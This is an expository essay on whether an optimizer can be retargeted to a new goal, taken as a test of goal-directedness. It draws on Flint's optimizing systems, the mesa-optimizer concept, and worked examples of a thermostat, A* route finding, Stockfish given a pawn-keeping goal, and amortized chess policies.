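# Retargetability as a Test of Goal-Directedness

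## What it means to retarget a system

A system is retargetable if a small change makes it pursue a different goal while it stays competent. For example, when a driver enters a new address into a satellite navigation device, the device finds the way there as well as it found the way to the previous one. Several writers on artificial intelligence and the theory of agency treat this property as the mark of a real optimizer. They reason that a system that can be redirected so easily must keep its goal in a *goal slot*, separate from the parts that pursue it. A goal slot is a separable part of the system, such as an input, a memory register, or a value inside a neural network, whose content determines which goal the system pursues.

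Training can produce a system that acts quickly and well toward one goal but has no slot for entering a second. Such a system may fail the retargetability test. Failure might show that it has no goal, or only that its goal is hard to access, depending on how one defines a goal.

*Where do goals come from* (2014) defines a goal as a set of states of the world that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve by its own action. If the goal is a vase on the table, the set includes states with the lamp on and states with the lamp off, because the lamp does not matter to the goal. In other settings the goal is a quantity, such as points in a game, and the agent does better the higher it gets. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. *Search* means comparing how well several possible actions or plans serve the goal. A *direct optimizer* searches when it acts,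 whereas an *amortized policy* returns an action from a mapping it learned earlier, through optimization during training.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In a 2020 essay, Alex Flint proposed a definition of optimization that does not require a mind or an intention. He defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate with another number while the program is running, it still arrives at the square root of two. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because if someone shifts one of them, the balls are likely to come to rest in a quite different arrangement.

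Flint then gives three measures for comparing such systems. Robustness is how many ways, and how strongly, one can disturb the system before it stops moving toward its target. Duality is how well one can distinguish the part that optimizes from the part being optimized. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can make the system optimize for a different target.

His comparison of a robot, a ball and a tree illustrates the third measure. The robot moves a vase to a certain spot. The duality is high because the robot is the engine and the vase is the object. The robot copes with many disturbances to the vase and the room, though many tiny disturbances to the robot itself would leave it inert. But a few tiny changes, made to the right memory registers, would cause the robot to move the vase to a different spot, and it would recover from disturbances on the way there just as it did before.

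A ball rolling in a valley also ends up in one place from many starting points, even if someone pushes it on the way, so it is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. But in general no microscopic change will make the ball settle somewhere else. The target depends on the shape of the whole valley, so moving the target requires reshaping the valley.

The tree is an intermediate case. It grows toward its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump. Giving it a different target, such as leaves of another shape, would require changing the genetic code in all of its cells at once. The change to each copy may be very small, so the difficulty is the number of copies. A tree therefore has something like a goal slot, except that its contents are copied across every cell instead of stored in one place. This matters for neural networks, where a goal might also be stored in very many places.

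All three are optimizing systems, so retargetability, not the definition, separates the robot from the ball. Flint's definition also applies to the whole system, including the vase and the room. An amortized policy driving a robot arm can therefore be part of an optimizing system without comparing any options, provided that the arm brings the vase back from wherever someone puts it. Flint excludes a neural network that only identifies faces in pictures, but that network has no effect on its inputs.

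One reader of the essay objected that its definition needs a process with a beginning and an end, and so seems to leave out a program that finds the minimum of a function in a single step, by algebra. Retargetability handles this case better, since one can give the program another function and see whether it minimizes that one too. Another reader pointed out that the size of a basin depends on how one describes the system. If the description includes enough dummy variables that always reset to zero, almost any system has an enormous basin and a small target. The word "microscopic" has the same weakness, because the size of a change also depends on the description.

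*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes the dependence explicit. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step under a fixed rule. An agent is a finite pattern *p* of live cells, a context *c* is a board in which the pattern is placed, and a goal is a set *P* of boards. The pattern is *robust* for *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every context in *C*, placing *p* in it eventually produces a board in *P*. A pattern *p* is *retargetable* for a set of goals *G* if there is a set of contexts *C* such that, for every goal *P* in *G*, some pattern *q* that differs from *p* by a small change is robust for *P* within *C*. Retargetability increases with the number or interest of the goals and with the size of the set of contexts, and it decreases as the necessary changes get larger.

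A glider gun is a pattern that fires a stream of small moving shapes, called gliders, across the board. Rotating the gun makes it fire into another quarter of the board, so it is retargetable for the four goals of the form "there is a glider in this quarter". The rotation is a small change when measured by the length of its description, although it alters many cells. A pattern that works as a Turing machine (a simple model of a general computer) is also retargetable, because writing a different input on its tape makes it produce a different output. This change is small by every measure in the essay.

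These systems pass the test too easily. Few people would say that a glider gun wants a glider in the north-east, and if writing a new input counts as a new goal, then nearly every computer program is retargetable. The definition does allow for such cases, since the gun has only four goals and works only where nothing blocks its line of fire, but a yes-or-no answer is not very informative. The essay also suggests that the two measures, robustness toward one target and ease of switching to another, may be hard to combine. If a small change can redirect a pattern, its surroundings can also redirect it by accident, as when another pattern on the board overwrites the machine's tape.

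### Two views of having a goal

On the behavioural view, a system has a goal if one can predict what the system does by assuming it has that goal. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a recent formal version by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function (a function that gives each outcome a number) to the extent that one can predict the decision well by assuming it optimizes that function. In the standard illustration, the hypothesis that a mouse in a maze is after the cheese predicts its turns if it turns toward the cheese at every junction, but not if it turns at random.

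This view focuses on what people mostly care about. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* argues that goal-directedness matters because we want to foresee a range of behaviours, some of them dangerous. However, the view has trouble with cases in which behaviour carries no information. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a maze with no cheese, where a mouse wandering about and a mouse looking for cheese produce the same behaviour, and a maze in which a black hole pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this problem by proving that no system is goal-directed toward something it cannot affect.

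A harder problem for retargeting is how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a single run through the maze is consistent with all three. We can't say that somebody has replaced one goal with another unless we can tell the two apart. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity, and that measuring it shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

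On the mechanistic view, a system has a goal if it contains a goal and a separable process that pursues it. The most influential statement of this view in AI safety is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (such as outputs, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and its behaviour does not settle the question. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

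The definition allows for two optimizers in one machine learning system. The first is the training algorithm, because it searches for network weights that do well on the training objective. The trained network may be a second. If it is, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it represents and uses to guide its search is its mesa-objective, which may differ from the training objective. Suppose a programmer rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn the objective "reach a door" or "reach something red", and nobody can tell which until a maze contains a blue door or a red object that is not a door.

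Hubinger and colleagues also explain why an objective inferred from behaviour is not enough. One can always construct an objective that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Bricks and bottle caps are perfect optimizers by that standard, so calling them optimizers is uninformative. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but they acknowledge in a note that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

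In the retargeting test, the experimenter changes something in the system, following the mechanistic view, and judges the result by what the system does, following the behavioural view. This gives the test an advantage over observation alone. The objective "do whatever the brick does" fits the brick's past behaviour perfectly, but it does not help someone who wants the brick to do something else. However, successful retargeting does not establish that the system performs any search. A toy car with a switch between two fixed routines, one that circles left and one that circles right, has a sort of goal slot but performs no search.

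On another view, retargetability is the wrong thing to test for. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues from theoretical biology that an organism's goal-directedness is its tendency to maintain the conditions for its own existence, and that goal-directedness should not be reduced to a target imposed from outside, as when a designer assigns a goal to a machine. If that is right, the clearest cases of goal-directedness may be those that nobody can retarget, since an organism that stopped maintaining itself to pursue something else would soon die. A defender of the test can accept this for the goal of staying alive and still apply the test to an organism's other goals. A dog, for example, can learn to fetch a different object.

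No definition has settled the dispute. *Defining optimization* lists finding a formal definition as a core problem, and separately calls for effective methods to determine in practice whether a given system optimizes. Retargeting is more promising as a method of this kind than as a definition, but the method must be stated more precisely.

### The test in a usable form

Let S be a system and let J_g(S) be its score on a goal g, averaged over some stated range of situations. Someone makes an edit to S that is meant to replace g by another goal g′, and the result is the system S′. Let B be a comparable system that engineers built or trained for g′ from the start. The *retained competence* of S under the edit is then

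R = J_g′(S′) / J_g′(B)

This ratio is this report's own measure, not a standard one in the literature. Suppose the vase robot puts the vase on the table in 95 trials out of 100. After an edit to its memory, it puts the vase on the shelf in 90 trials out of 100, while a robot of the same make built for the shelf succeeds in 96. Retained competence, R, is 90/96, or about 0.94. If the edited robot had knocked the vase over every time, R would be 0, and the edit would have destroyed a competence without redirecting it.

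The ratio makes sense only under some conditions. A score of zero must mean no success, or success no better than chance, because otherwise a system that does nothing could get a respectable ratio. The unedited system must score badly on g′, since the edit can't be credited with a result that would have happened anyway. And where the two goals conflict, the score on g should fall after the edit. For example, a robot that now puts the vase on the shelf but then carries it back to the table has taken on an extra task and still has its original goal.

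Four questions apply to every case:

1. Where is the goal slot?
2. How large is the edit?
3. What range of goals does the slot accept?
4. How much competence survives?

The middle two questions correspond to quantities in the Game of Life definition. The last is a looser version of that definition's robustness requirement, which a pattern meets only if it succeeds in every context, whereas real systems mostly succeed some of the time. The question about location has no counterpart in the definition, because the definition allows a change anywhere in the pattern. Location still matters, because finding a slot inside a network that nobody designed to have one is evidence about how the network works, unlike finding a slot at the input where the designers put it.

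The toy car differs from more interesting systems in the range of goals it accepts. Its slot accepts two goals, and its maker had to build a routine for each. At the other extreme, a process that the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls general-purpose search takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it. The more goals a slot accepts that nobody prepared for, the less plausible it is that the system stores a separate routine for each.

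### The thermostat

A thermostat seems to be the simplest system that could pass the retargetability test. It belongs to a tradition that *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, in which a system is goal-directed if it senses a gap between the current state and a target state and acts to reduce that gap. The dial is the slot that holds the target. Turning it can retarget the thermostat to any temperature the heater can reach, and the thermostat keeps nearly all its competence at regulating temperature.

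Tampering with the sensor can also make the room warmer. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and someone alters the sensor so that it reads three degrees too low. The heater then runs until the sensor reads 20, at which point the room is at 23. Turning the dial to 23 would have had the same effect. In general, if the dial is set to *r* and the sensor reads low by *b*, the room settles at *r* + *b*, and an observer cannot tell from the temperature alone how much of the sum came from the dial. A more powerful heating element would warm the room faster but leave the final temperature unchanged.

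Most people would say that turning the dial gives the thermostat a new goal, while tampering with the sensor leaves the goal alone and feeds the thermostat false information. But if we score the system by how close the room comes to 23 degrees, it retains the same competence in both cases. The circuit itself doesn't distinguish them either. *Behavior: The Control of Perception* points out that a control system is in some sense agnostic about what it senses, and that it receives its reference level from the environment much as it receives any other input. The thermostat responds to the difference between two signals, so shifting either one can bring the room to 23 degrees.

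One reader of Flint's essay suggested that the goal lies at the last point in the causal chain where a change still alters the target. This does not quite settle where the thermostat's goal lies, because the dial and the sensor feed into the same comparison and neither comes after the other. But tampering with the sensor and turning the dial differ in how the system behaves after a further change. Replacing the faulty sensor with a sound one returns the tampered thermostat to holding the room at 20 degrees, while the one with the turned dial still holds it at 23. Similarly, a wall display connected to the same sensor would be wrong by three degrees after the tampering but still right after a turn of the dial.

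So an edit counts as a change of goal only if it leaves the system's information about the world intact, and checking this requires looking at more than the final result. The same applies to the mouse. If someone moves the cheese to another corner and the mouse goes there, its destination has changed, but on the natural reading it still wants the cheese. An observer knows beforehand which part of the thermostat is the sensor and which object is the cheese, but the parts of a trained network have no such labels. If an experimenter changes a value inside the network and the system goes somewhere new, the experimenter still has to find out whether the edit changed what the system pursues or only its information about where that thing is.

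## A route planner and a chess engine given new goals

A satellite navigation device easily accepts a new address, and A* (pronounced "A-star"), the best-known route-finding algorithm, shows why. A* takes a map of places connected by roads, a start and a destination, and returns the shortest route. It is a direct optimizer because it works out the route on request by comparing alternatives.

### How A* finds a route

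A* keeps a list, called the frontier, of places that it has reached but not yet explored beyond. For each place *n* on the frontier it stores two numbers. One is g(n), the length of the best route it has found so far from the start to *n*. The other is h(n), an estimate of the distance still to go. This estimate is the *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that tells a search which options to examine first, and on a road map it is usually the straight-line distance to the destination. The algorithm then repeats a single step. It takes from the frontier the place with the lowest sum

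f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

and puts that place's neighbours on the frontier, or lowers their g if the new way of reaching them is shorter. It stops when the place it takes is the destination.

Suppose a driver wants to go from S to G. Roads lead from S to A (3 km) and from S to B (4 km). A winding mountain road leads from A to G (9 km). Other roads lead from B to C (4 km) and from C to G (3 km). The straight-line distance to G is 5 km from A, 6 km from B and 3 km from C.

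| Step | Place taken | Frontier afterwards, with g + h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 3 + 5 = 8; B: 4 + 6 = 10 |
| 2 | A | B: 10; G: 12 + 0 = 12 |
| 3 | B | C: 8 + 3 = 11; G: 12 |
| 4 | C | G: 11 + 0 = 11 |
| 5 | G | finished, with a route of 11 km |

After the second step, the program has found a route to G over the mountain, but it keeps searching because a route through B might be shorter. It finds that shorter route two steps later. A* always returns the shortest route as long as the heuristic never exceeds the true remaining distance.

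The goal slot is an input that accepts every place on the map, so sending the driver to C instead requires changing only one place name. This changes the stopping rule and the point to which the program measures straight-line distances, while the map and the repeated step stay the same. The program now returns the 8 km route through B. An engineer building a planner for C would have written the same program, so retained competence is exactly 1.

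### Wentworth's general-purpose search

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth (2022) treats A* as a small example of general-purpose search. A general-purpose search takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. His main example is a colleague who, within a couple of years, built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and moderated online debates, mostly without having done such things before.

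The definition doesn't specify how a system gets from the goal to the plan. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Oliver Sourbut objected that it seems to cover solving equations by a fixed formula. He would keep the word "search" for processes that weigh proposals. Wentworth deliberately left the definition loose. Many of his readers pictured search as producing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, and he points out that neither people nor A* work like that. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store checks the calendar first, because free time is scarce, and then picks a nearby shop, without ever listing complete trips.

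Wentworth expects retargetability because search calls itself to solve subproblems. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may pass through Sacramento, and getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento is another route-finding problem with its own destination. A single process that accepts any destination can solve both problems, while one with Seattle built in could not solve the smaller one. *Searching for Search*, an essay on how one might find search inside neural networks, concludes that even a system trained for a single target benefits from being retargetable if it breaks its problem into subproblems. Whether training produces such systems is disputed. The argument also shows only that the system can accept different subgoals, and the final goal could still be built into whatever part chooses them.

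Heuristics are the obvious difficulty. A search without them is usually too slow to be useful, and they tend to be specialized. Straight-line distance, for example, helps plan a route but doesn't help moderate a debate. If every new goal needed new heuristics, a search could be given a new goal but would usually be too slow to achieve it. Wentworth has two answers to this problem.

General methods exist for producing heuristics, and the best understood is problem relaxation. The solver ignores some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the full one. If the solver ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and the length of that line is the straight-line heuristic that A* uses. Removing walls never makes the shortest path longer, so the estimate can't exceed the true distance, as A* requires. The procedure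 works for any exit, and in principle for problems other than mazes.

Wentworth's other answer is that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Looking for a free slot first helps a busy person plan a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. The rule would be less useful to someone with plenty of time, but what the time is for hardly matters. He explains this by the constraints that all problems in one environment share, such as the laws of physics or a limited budget. If heuristics come from relaxing constraints, problems with the same constraints will have much the same heuristics. Commercial route planning gives the claim some support. Practical systems generally outperform plain A* by processing the road map in advance, which speeds up the search for a route to any destination.

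In all these cases, however, the new goal is the same kind as the old one, a different place on the same map or a different appointment in the same calendar. One reader's summary of the essay limits the claim to similar types of goals. This limit is important because A* can plan a route to any destination on the map but can't be given every kind of goal. If the goal is the longest tour that never passes through a town twice, straight-line distance is no guide, and taking the lowest sum first no longer suits the problem.

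### Stockfish told to keep its pawns

In a discussion of Wentworth's ideas, a critic offered the chess engine Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish combines a search, which the critic agreed is retargetable, with specialized heuristics that help only with winning. If the goal changes to maximizing its number of pawns, the heuristics no longer help. The critic defined this new goal as the largest number of pawns the engine ever has. Every player achieves that before the first move, because each side starts with eight pawns and can't gain more. A workable version gives the engine one point for each of its pawns still on the board after forty moves, and nothing if the game ends sooner.

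Stockfish chooses its moves by minimax, as its developers explain in their FAQ. It examines its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on to some depth. It assigns a number, called the evaluation, to the position at the end of each line, and picks the move that leads to the best number if the opponent always gives the best reply. Alpha-beta pruning speeds this up by abandoning a line as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than an alternative already found, and this never changes the result.

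Nothing in the method refers to winning, so if a programmer replaces the evaluation with a count of pawns, the search runs as before and returns the move that keeps the most pawns within its depth. *Searching for Search* similarly describes the target as an evaluation function in Monte Carlo tree search, another method for games, and as a coordinate in A*. Minimax assumes the opponent has the opposite goal, so the edited engine plans for an opponent who tries to capture its pawns, even if the real opponent is trying to checkmate it.

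The difficulty is where the evaluation comes from. For years experts wrote it by hand as a combination of chess concepts. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network, of a type called NNUE, that does the same job and needs only partial recalculation after each move. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game match between the two evaluations within the same search. The network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for about 63% of the points. Both evaluations were meant to help the engine win, so the change did not retarget it. The match does show that the evaluation can be replaced, and how much an engine's strength depends on having a good one.

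The Stockfish developers removed the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1, so the program no longer contains a handwritten pawn value that someone could raise. The engine still reports its evaluations in "pawns", but an advantage of 1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning.

Stockfish's network learns to evaluate from examples, each a position with a score attached. Since 2021, some of these have come from Leela Chess Zero, a separate open project that announced this in *The importance of open data* (2021). Leela's own, much larger network learned from millions of games it played against itself. For version 19, the Stockfish developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network. Their training software can also rank candidate networks by having them play each other. The standard at each stage is how well a position or a network does in games that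 both sides try to win.

For a pawn keeper, the resulting advice can be exactly wrong. Suppose the engine has a king and one pawn against a lone king, and the pawn is one step from the last rank, where it would become a queen. Promoting the pawn usually wins the game, but it leaves the pawn keeper with no pawns.

The other parts of the engine fare differently.

| Part of the engine | After the change of goal |
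|---|---|
| Rules of movement, minimax, alpha-beta pruning | survive unchanged |
| Scores for checkmate and for draws | need rewriting, a matter of a few lines |
| Rules for skipping unpromising lines and extending important ones | need refitting |
| Layout of the network and the training software | survive |
| Values inside the network | need retraining |
| Training positions | survive, but every one needs a new score |
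| Endgame tables | useless until someone computes new ones |

The skipping rules need refitting because the developers test proposed changes to the engine by playing many games and keep the rules that help it win. A line that looks hopeless for winning may be the one that saves a pawn. Endgame tables list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. When the search finds a forced way into a winning position in the tables, Stockfish reports a score close to 200, and a score of 199.50 means that the position is 25 moves away. This score does not take pawns into account. The method that produced the tables works backwards from finished games and could produce tables for pawns too, but someone would have to run it again from the beginning.

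So the goal of winning is in several places, a little like the target of Flint's tree, which has a copy in every cell. If a programmer replaced only the evaluation, the engine would still rank checkmate above any number of pawns, and would therefore end games that it needs to prolong. The goal also has smaller effects on the code. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the 2020 version shrinks its evaluation towards zero as a game nears the limit of fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, after which a player can claim a draw. The programmer would have to remove this adjustment, because an engine meant to keep pawns doesn't need to avoid draws.

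### Do the heuristics survive?

A defender of Wentworth can reply that much of what a chess network learns is about chess rather than about winning. The Stockfish developers added threats to the network's inputs in version 18 and features for pairs of pawns in version 19. A player who wants to keep pawns needs to know which pieces are under attack just as much as a player who wants to win. The pawn keeper must also avoid checkmate for forty moves, so it can still use what the network has learned about king safety. Retraining might then need to change only the later parts of the network, which turn these facts into a score. That is plausible, but it is a guess about this network, and even if it is right, the network would still need some retraining.

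The overlap between the goals also makes the test harder to interpret. Extra pawns often help win games, so an unedited Stockfish would probably keep a fair number of them anyway. A goal that conflicts with winning, such as losing every piece as fast as possible, would give a clearer result.

Another possible reply is problem relaxation. A solver could ignore all of the opponent's moves except captures and count how many pawns would be lost, which gives a heuristic for the new goal that takes little computation and no training. The 2020 match gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Human experts had written the old evaluation from chess concepts and tuned it on test games, and a trained network beat it soundly. A heuristic from a quick relaxation would have to compete with a network trained to keep pawns. The critic also doubted that equally good heuristics must exist for every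 goal, and argued that if they do, finding them probably takes an entirely separate learning process.

Stockfish reverses Wentworth's pattern in one respect. Its evaluation carries over to Fischer Random Chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and the developers report that version 18 improved there too. So these heuristics still work after a modest change of environment but fail after a change of goal. The variant keeps the rules of movement, though, and games that differ more require separate programs built on Stockfish's code.

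The engine can switch between the opposite goals of winning as White and winning as Black without playing any worse. Like the route planner, it handles new goals well if they are of the kind its makers prepared for, and badly otherwise. The two systems differ mainly in how many goals of that kind they have, since a map may have a million destinations and a chess game has two sides. Wentworth's claim about heuristics therefore looks right for new goals of the same kind but doubtful for goals of a different kind. His colleague's list of jobs matters because it includes goals of different kinds.

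Another defender similarly replied that specialized systems may well lose all their ability when their goal changes, but people worry about general systems, and these are not general. The critic answered that general agents are uneven too. People are fully general in some sense, but they are much better at seeking status than at making large cubes of iron. An agent given a new goal would keep some ability to pursue it but would fall behind agents with heuristics for that goal. How much this matters depends on whether such rivals exist, which the two sides disagreed about.

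### Competence and the computing budget

A planner that loses its heuristics but keeps its search can still find the right answer if it has enough time. For example, a planner might move one square at a time north, south, east or west on an open grid, with its destination 100 squares due east of the start. If the heuristic counts the moves remaining, A* examines only the 101 squares on the straight line to the destination. With no heuristic (h = 0), it searches evenly in all directions and examines about 20,000 squares. With a heuristic left over from an old destination 100 squares due west of the start, it examines about 40,000, because it explores the wrong side first.

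All three versions return a shortest route, even though the leftover heuristic makes the program examine squares in a bad order, because the estimate never changes by more than one between neighbouring squares. If the program may examine 50,000 squares, each version has a retained competence of 1. If it may examine only 1,000, the version with the right heuristic still scores 1 and the others score 0. The retained competence of a planner that has lost its heuristics therefore depends on the search budget, and the comparison system must work within the same budget.

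Extra computing soon makes up for the missing heuristic on the grid, but not in chess. The Stockfish developers estimate that a search that skips nothing could realistically reach a depth of 8 or perhaps 10 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). A position usually allows 20 to 40 moves, but with its skipping rules, version 15.1 followed only about 1.5 of them at each half-move when searching to a depth of 50. That comes to roughly 640 million positions (1.5⁵⁰), and version 18 can search over 500 million a second on the best hardware. Even in the best case, alpha-beta pruning alone must examine about the square root of all possible lines. With 30 moves available at each half-move, a depth of 50 would require about 10³⁷ positions (30²⁵), too many for any computer to ever examine.

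That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the skipping rules, because a search that discards over 90% of the moves is not a complete search to depth 50, and Stockfish misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would find. But it shows why the critic said that heuristics multiply the power of a search rather than add to it. The critic compared sorting a list by an efficient method with shuffling it at random until it is in order. The advantage grows with the size of the problem, so a fixed amount of extra computing cannot replace it.

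The one advantage of a plain pawn count is that it takes almost no time to compute. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) reports that the engine slowed from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million when the developers introduced the network. Going back to a simple count might therefore double the speed, but with 30 moves to choose from, that is not enough to search even one half-move deeper.

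An engine that counts pawns and searches eight half-moves ahead (four moves for each side) would detect most direct attacks on its pawns but miss a slow attack that takes twenty moves. Its retained competence, measured against an engine trained to keep pawns, would probably be well below 1 at ordinary playing speeds, although this is a thought experiment and nobody in the discussion put a number on it. With unlimited time, its retained competence would rise to 1, because a search that reaches the end of every game needs no evaluation.

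A low figure here would show that much of Stockfish's skill is in components that training had already optimized for one goal. It would not be evidence that Stockfish lacks a search or a goal, since the search is visible in its code. Some chess networks rely on training even more and play without any search.

Retraining those components for pawns would raise the retained competence again, but the edit would no longer be small. It would require rescoring hundreds of billions of positions, training a new network on them and refitting the skipping rules. If the test allowed changes that large, Flint's ball would also pass, because someone could reshape the valley to make the ball roll somewhere else.

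## A policy trained to copy a planner for one goal

Some chess programs play without search. A neural network takes in the board and returns a move in a single pass. It plays well because it was trained to copy the judgements of an engine that does search. Such a program is an amortized policy for one goal. It behaves much as if it were trying to win, but it has no obvious place to enter a different goal, which makes it the hardest case for the retargetability test.

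### Direct and amortized optimization

The AI researcher Beren Millidge takes the contrast between direct and amortized optimization from Bayesian statistics, where the problem is to find the settings θ of a probability distribution that best account for some data x. A direct optimizer solves this problem afresh for each x:

θ* = argmin_θ KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)]

Here p is a model of how settings and data go together, q is the distribution being fitted, KL measures how far q is from p, and argmin_θ means the θ that makes this distance smallest. An amortized optimizer starts from a data set D of problems that already have solutions, (x₁, θ₁*), (x₂, θ₂*) and so on. It adjusts the parameters φ of a function f until the function's answers come as close as possible, on average, to those solutions:

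φ* = argmin_φ E_D[L(θ*, f_φ(x))]

L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and E_D is the average over the data set. Once f has been fitted, each new problem takes only one evaluation of it. Fitting f takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all the later uses, which is why the method is called "amortized".

The contrast carries over to agents. Let Q_g(s, a) be how well action *a* serves goal *g* in situation *s*.

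- Direct: a*(s) = argmax_a Q_g(s, a)
- Amortized: φ* = argmin_φ E_D[L(a*(s), f_φ(s))], and then a = f_φ*(s)

A direct optimizer evaluates a formula containing *g* every time it acts, so someone can replace *g* with g′. In the amortized case, *g* affects only the answers a*(s) in the training data. The finished policy no longer needs that data and takes only *s* as input.

With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best action in any situation, while an amortized optimizer would fit its data as closely as possible. The amortized optimizer's behavior in an unfamiliar situation depends on how well its learned function generalizes. Many strong systems combine the two methods. For example, Stockfish uses a trained evaluation in its search. Millidge thinks people also combine them, acting on habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they are concentrating.

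### Three programs on a small grid

A piece moves one square at a time up, down, left or right on an empty five-by-five grid. The goal is the top right corner. An engineer runs a planner once from each square, writes down the first move it returns, and then deletes the planner. This leaves a lookup table with 25 entries. A piece that follows the table moves right to the last column, then up, and stops in the corner. The table is on the left below, with ■ for "stop".

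```
→ → → → ■        ■ ← ← ← ←
→ → → → ↑        → → → → ↑
→ → → → ↑        → → → → ↑
→ → → → ↑        → → → → ↑
→ → → → ↑        → → → → ↑
```

If the goal moves to the top left corner, the old table doesn't reach it from any of the other 24 squares, because it never moves the piece left, and from the square just below the new goal it moves the piece right instead of up.

Changing the five entries in the top row, as shown on the right, is enough to bring the piece to the new goal from every square. Fewer changes would not be enough, because a piece in the last column has to move left four times and then stop, and the old table contains no "left" entries. But the routes are inefficient. From the square below the goal, the piece goes right along its row, up one square and back along the top row, which takes nine moves instead of one.

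Making every route as short as possible takes 21 changes. All 20 entries in the first four columns are "right", which is now wrong, and the "stop" in the old corner must become "left". Only the four "up" entries in the last column can stay.

The planner needs one new pair of coordinates, just as the route planner needed a new address. A third program could get the same result without planning. It would combine separate tables for each of the 25 possible goals into one table of 625 entries, with the goal and the current square as inputs. Entering the new corner as the goal would select a different 25 entries, all correct. Neural networks can also learn policies that take a goal as an input.

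| Program | Change for the new goal | Starting squares that reach it | Average route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table for one goal | none | 0 of 24 | – |
| Table for one goal | 5 of 25 entries | 24 of 24 | 7.5 moves |
| Table for one goal | 21 of 25 entries | 24 of 24 | 4.2 moves |
| Planner | one pair of coordinates | 24 of 24 | 4.2 moves |
| Table for all goals | one pair of coordinates | 24 of 24 | 4.2 moves |

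The five-entry edit has a retained competence R of 1 if runs are scored only on reaching the goal. If a run must also finish within eight moves, the length of the shortest route from the farthest square, the edited table succeeds from 14 of the 24 starting squares and the planner from all of them, so R falls to about 0.58.

The 625-entry table has an R of 1 under either rule, although, like the toy car, it compares no options. It differs from the planner in the range of goals it can handle. If a goal can be any set of squares, such as "either of the two left corners", the grid has 2²⁵ − 1 goals, or about 33.5 million. A table for all of them would need about 840 million entries, while the planner would need only a list of acceptable squares and a rule to stop at the first one it reaches.

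### A chess network without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) turned Stockfish into a policy in much the same way. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate the positions from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one machine about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the estimate from the board and the move. Their largest network has 270 million parameters.

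On the grid, the engineer could store an answer for every square. Chess has far too many positions for that, and almost every new game soon reaches one that is missing from the training data, so the network must generalize. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Elo ratings estimate playing strength from game results, and the best human players reach about 3000. Against other programs, the network reached only 2299, while Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2713. With that gap, the network would be expected to score about one point in every twelve games against Stockfish.

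The program does compare options in a limited sense, since it predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction. One critic of Millidge's distinction observed that a transformer that always gives its top-scoring output also takes a maximum, and wondered whether the real difference is that a direct optimizer has a simple evaluation function that never changes.

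The final comparison, which picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, is a limited goal slot. If a programmer replaced "highest" with "lowest", the program would probably be good at losing to an opponent who wants to win, because its training covered bad moves as well as good ones. Choosing the move with a prediction nearest 50% might make it play for a draw. But the slot accepts only goals that depend on the predicted chance of winning, so a programmer couldn't use it to make the program keep its pawns.

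Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that predicts Stockfish's move directly, and this version lacks even the small slot. Reversing its choice would select the move Stockfish was least likely to play, which need not be the worst one. Strong play does not depend on the final comparison either. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela Chess Zero played against itself with search. When the network plays the move to which it gives the highest probability, it is rated 2374, compared with 2299 for the earlier network in the same kind of tournament, and it uses less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. Comparing the predicted results of all legal moves raises its rating to 2466.

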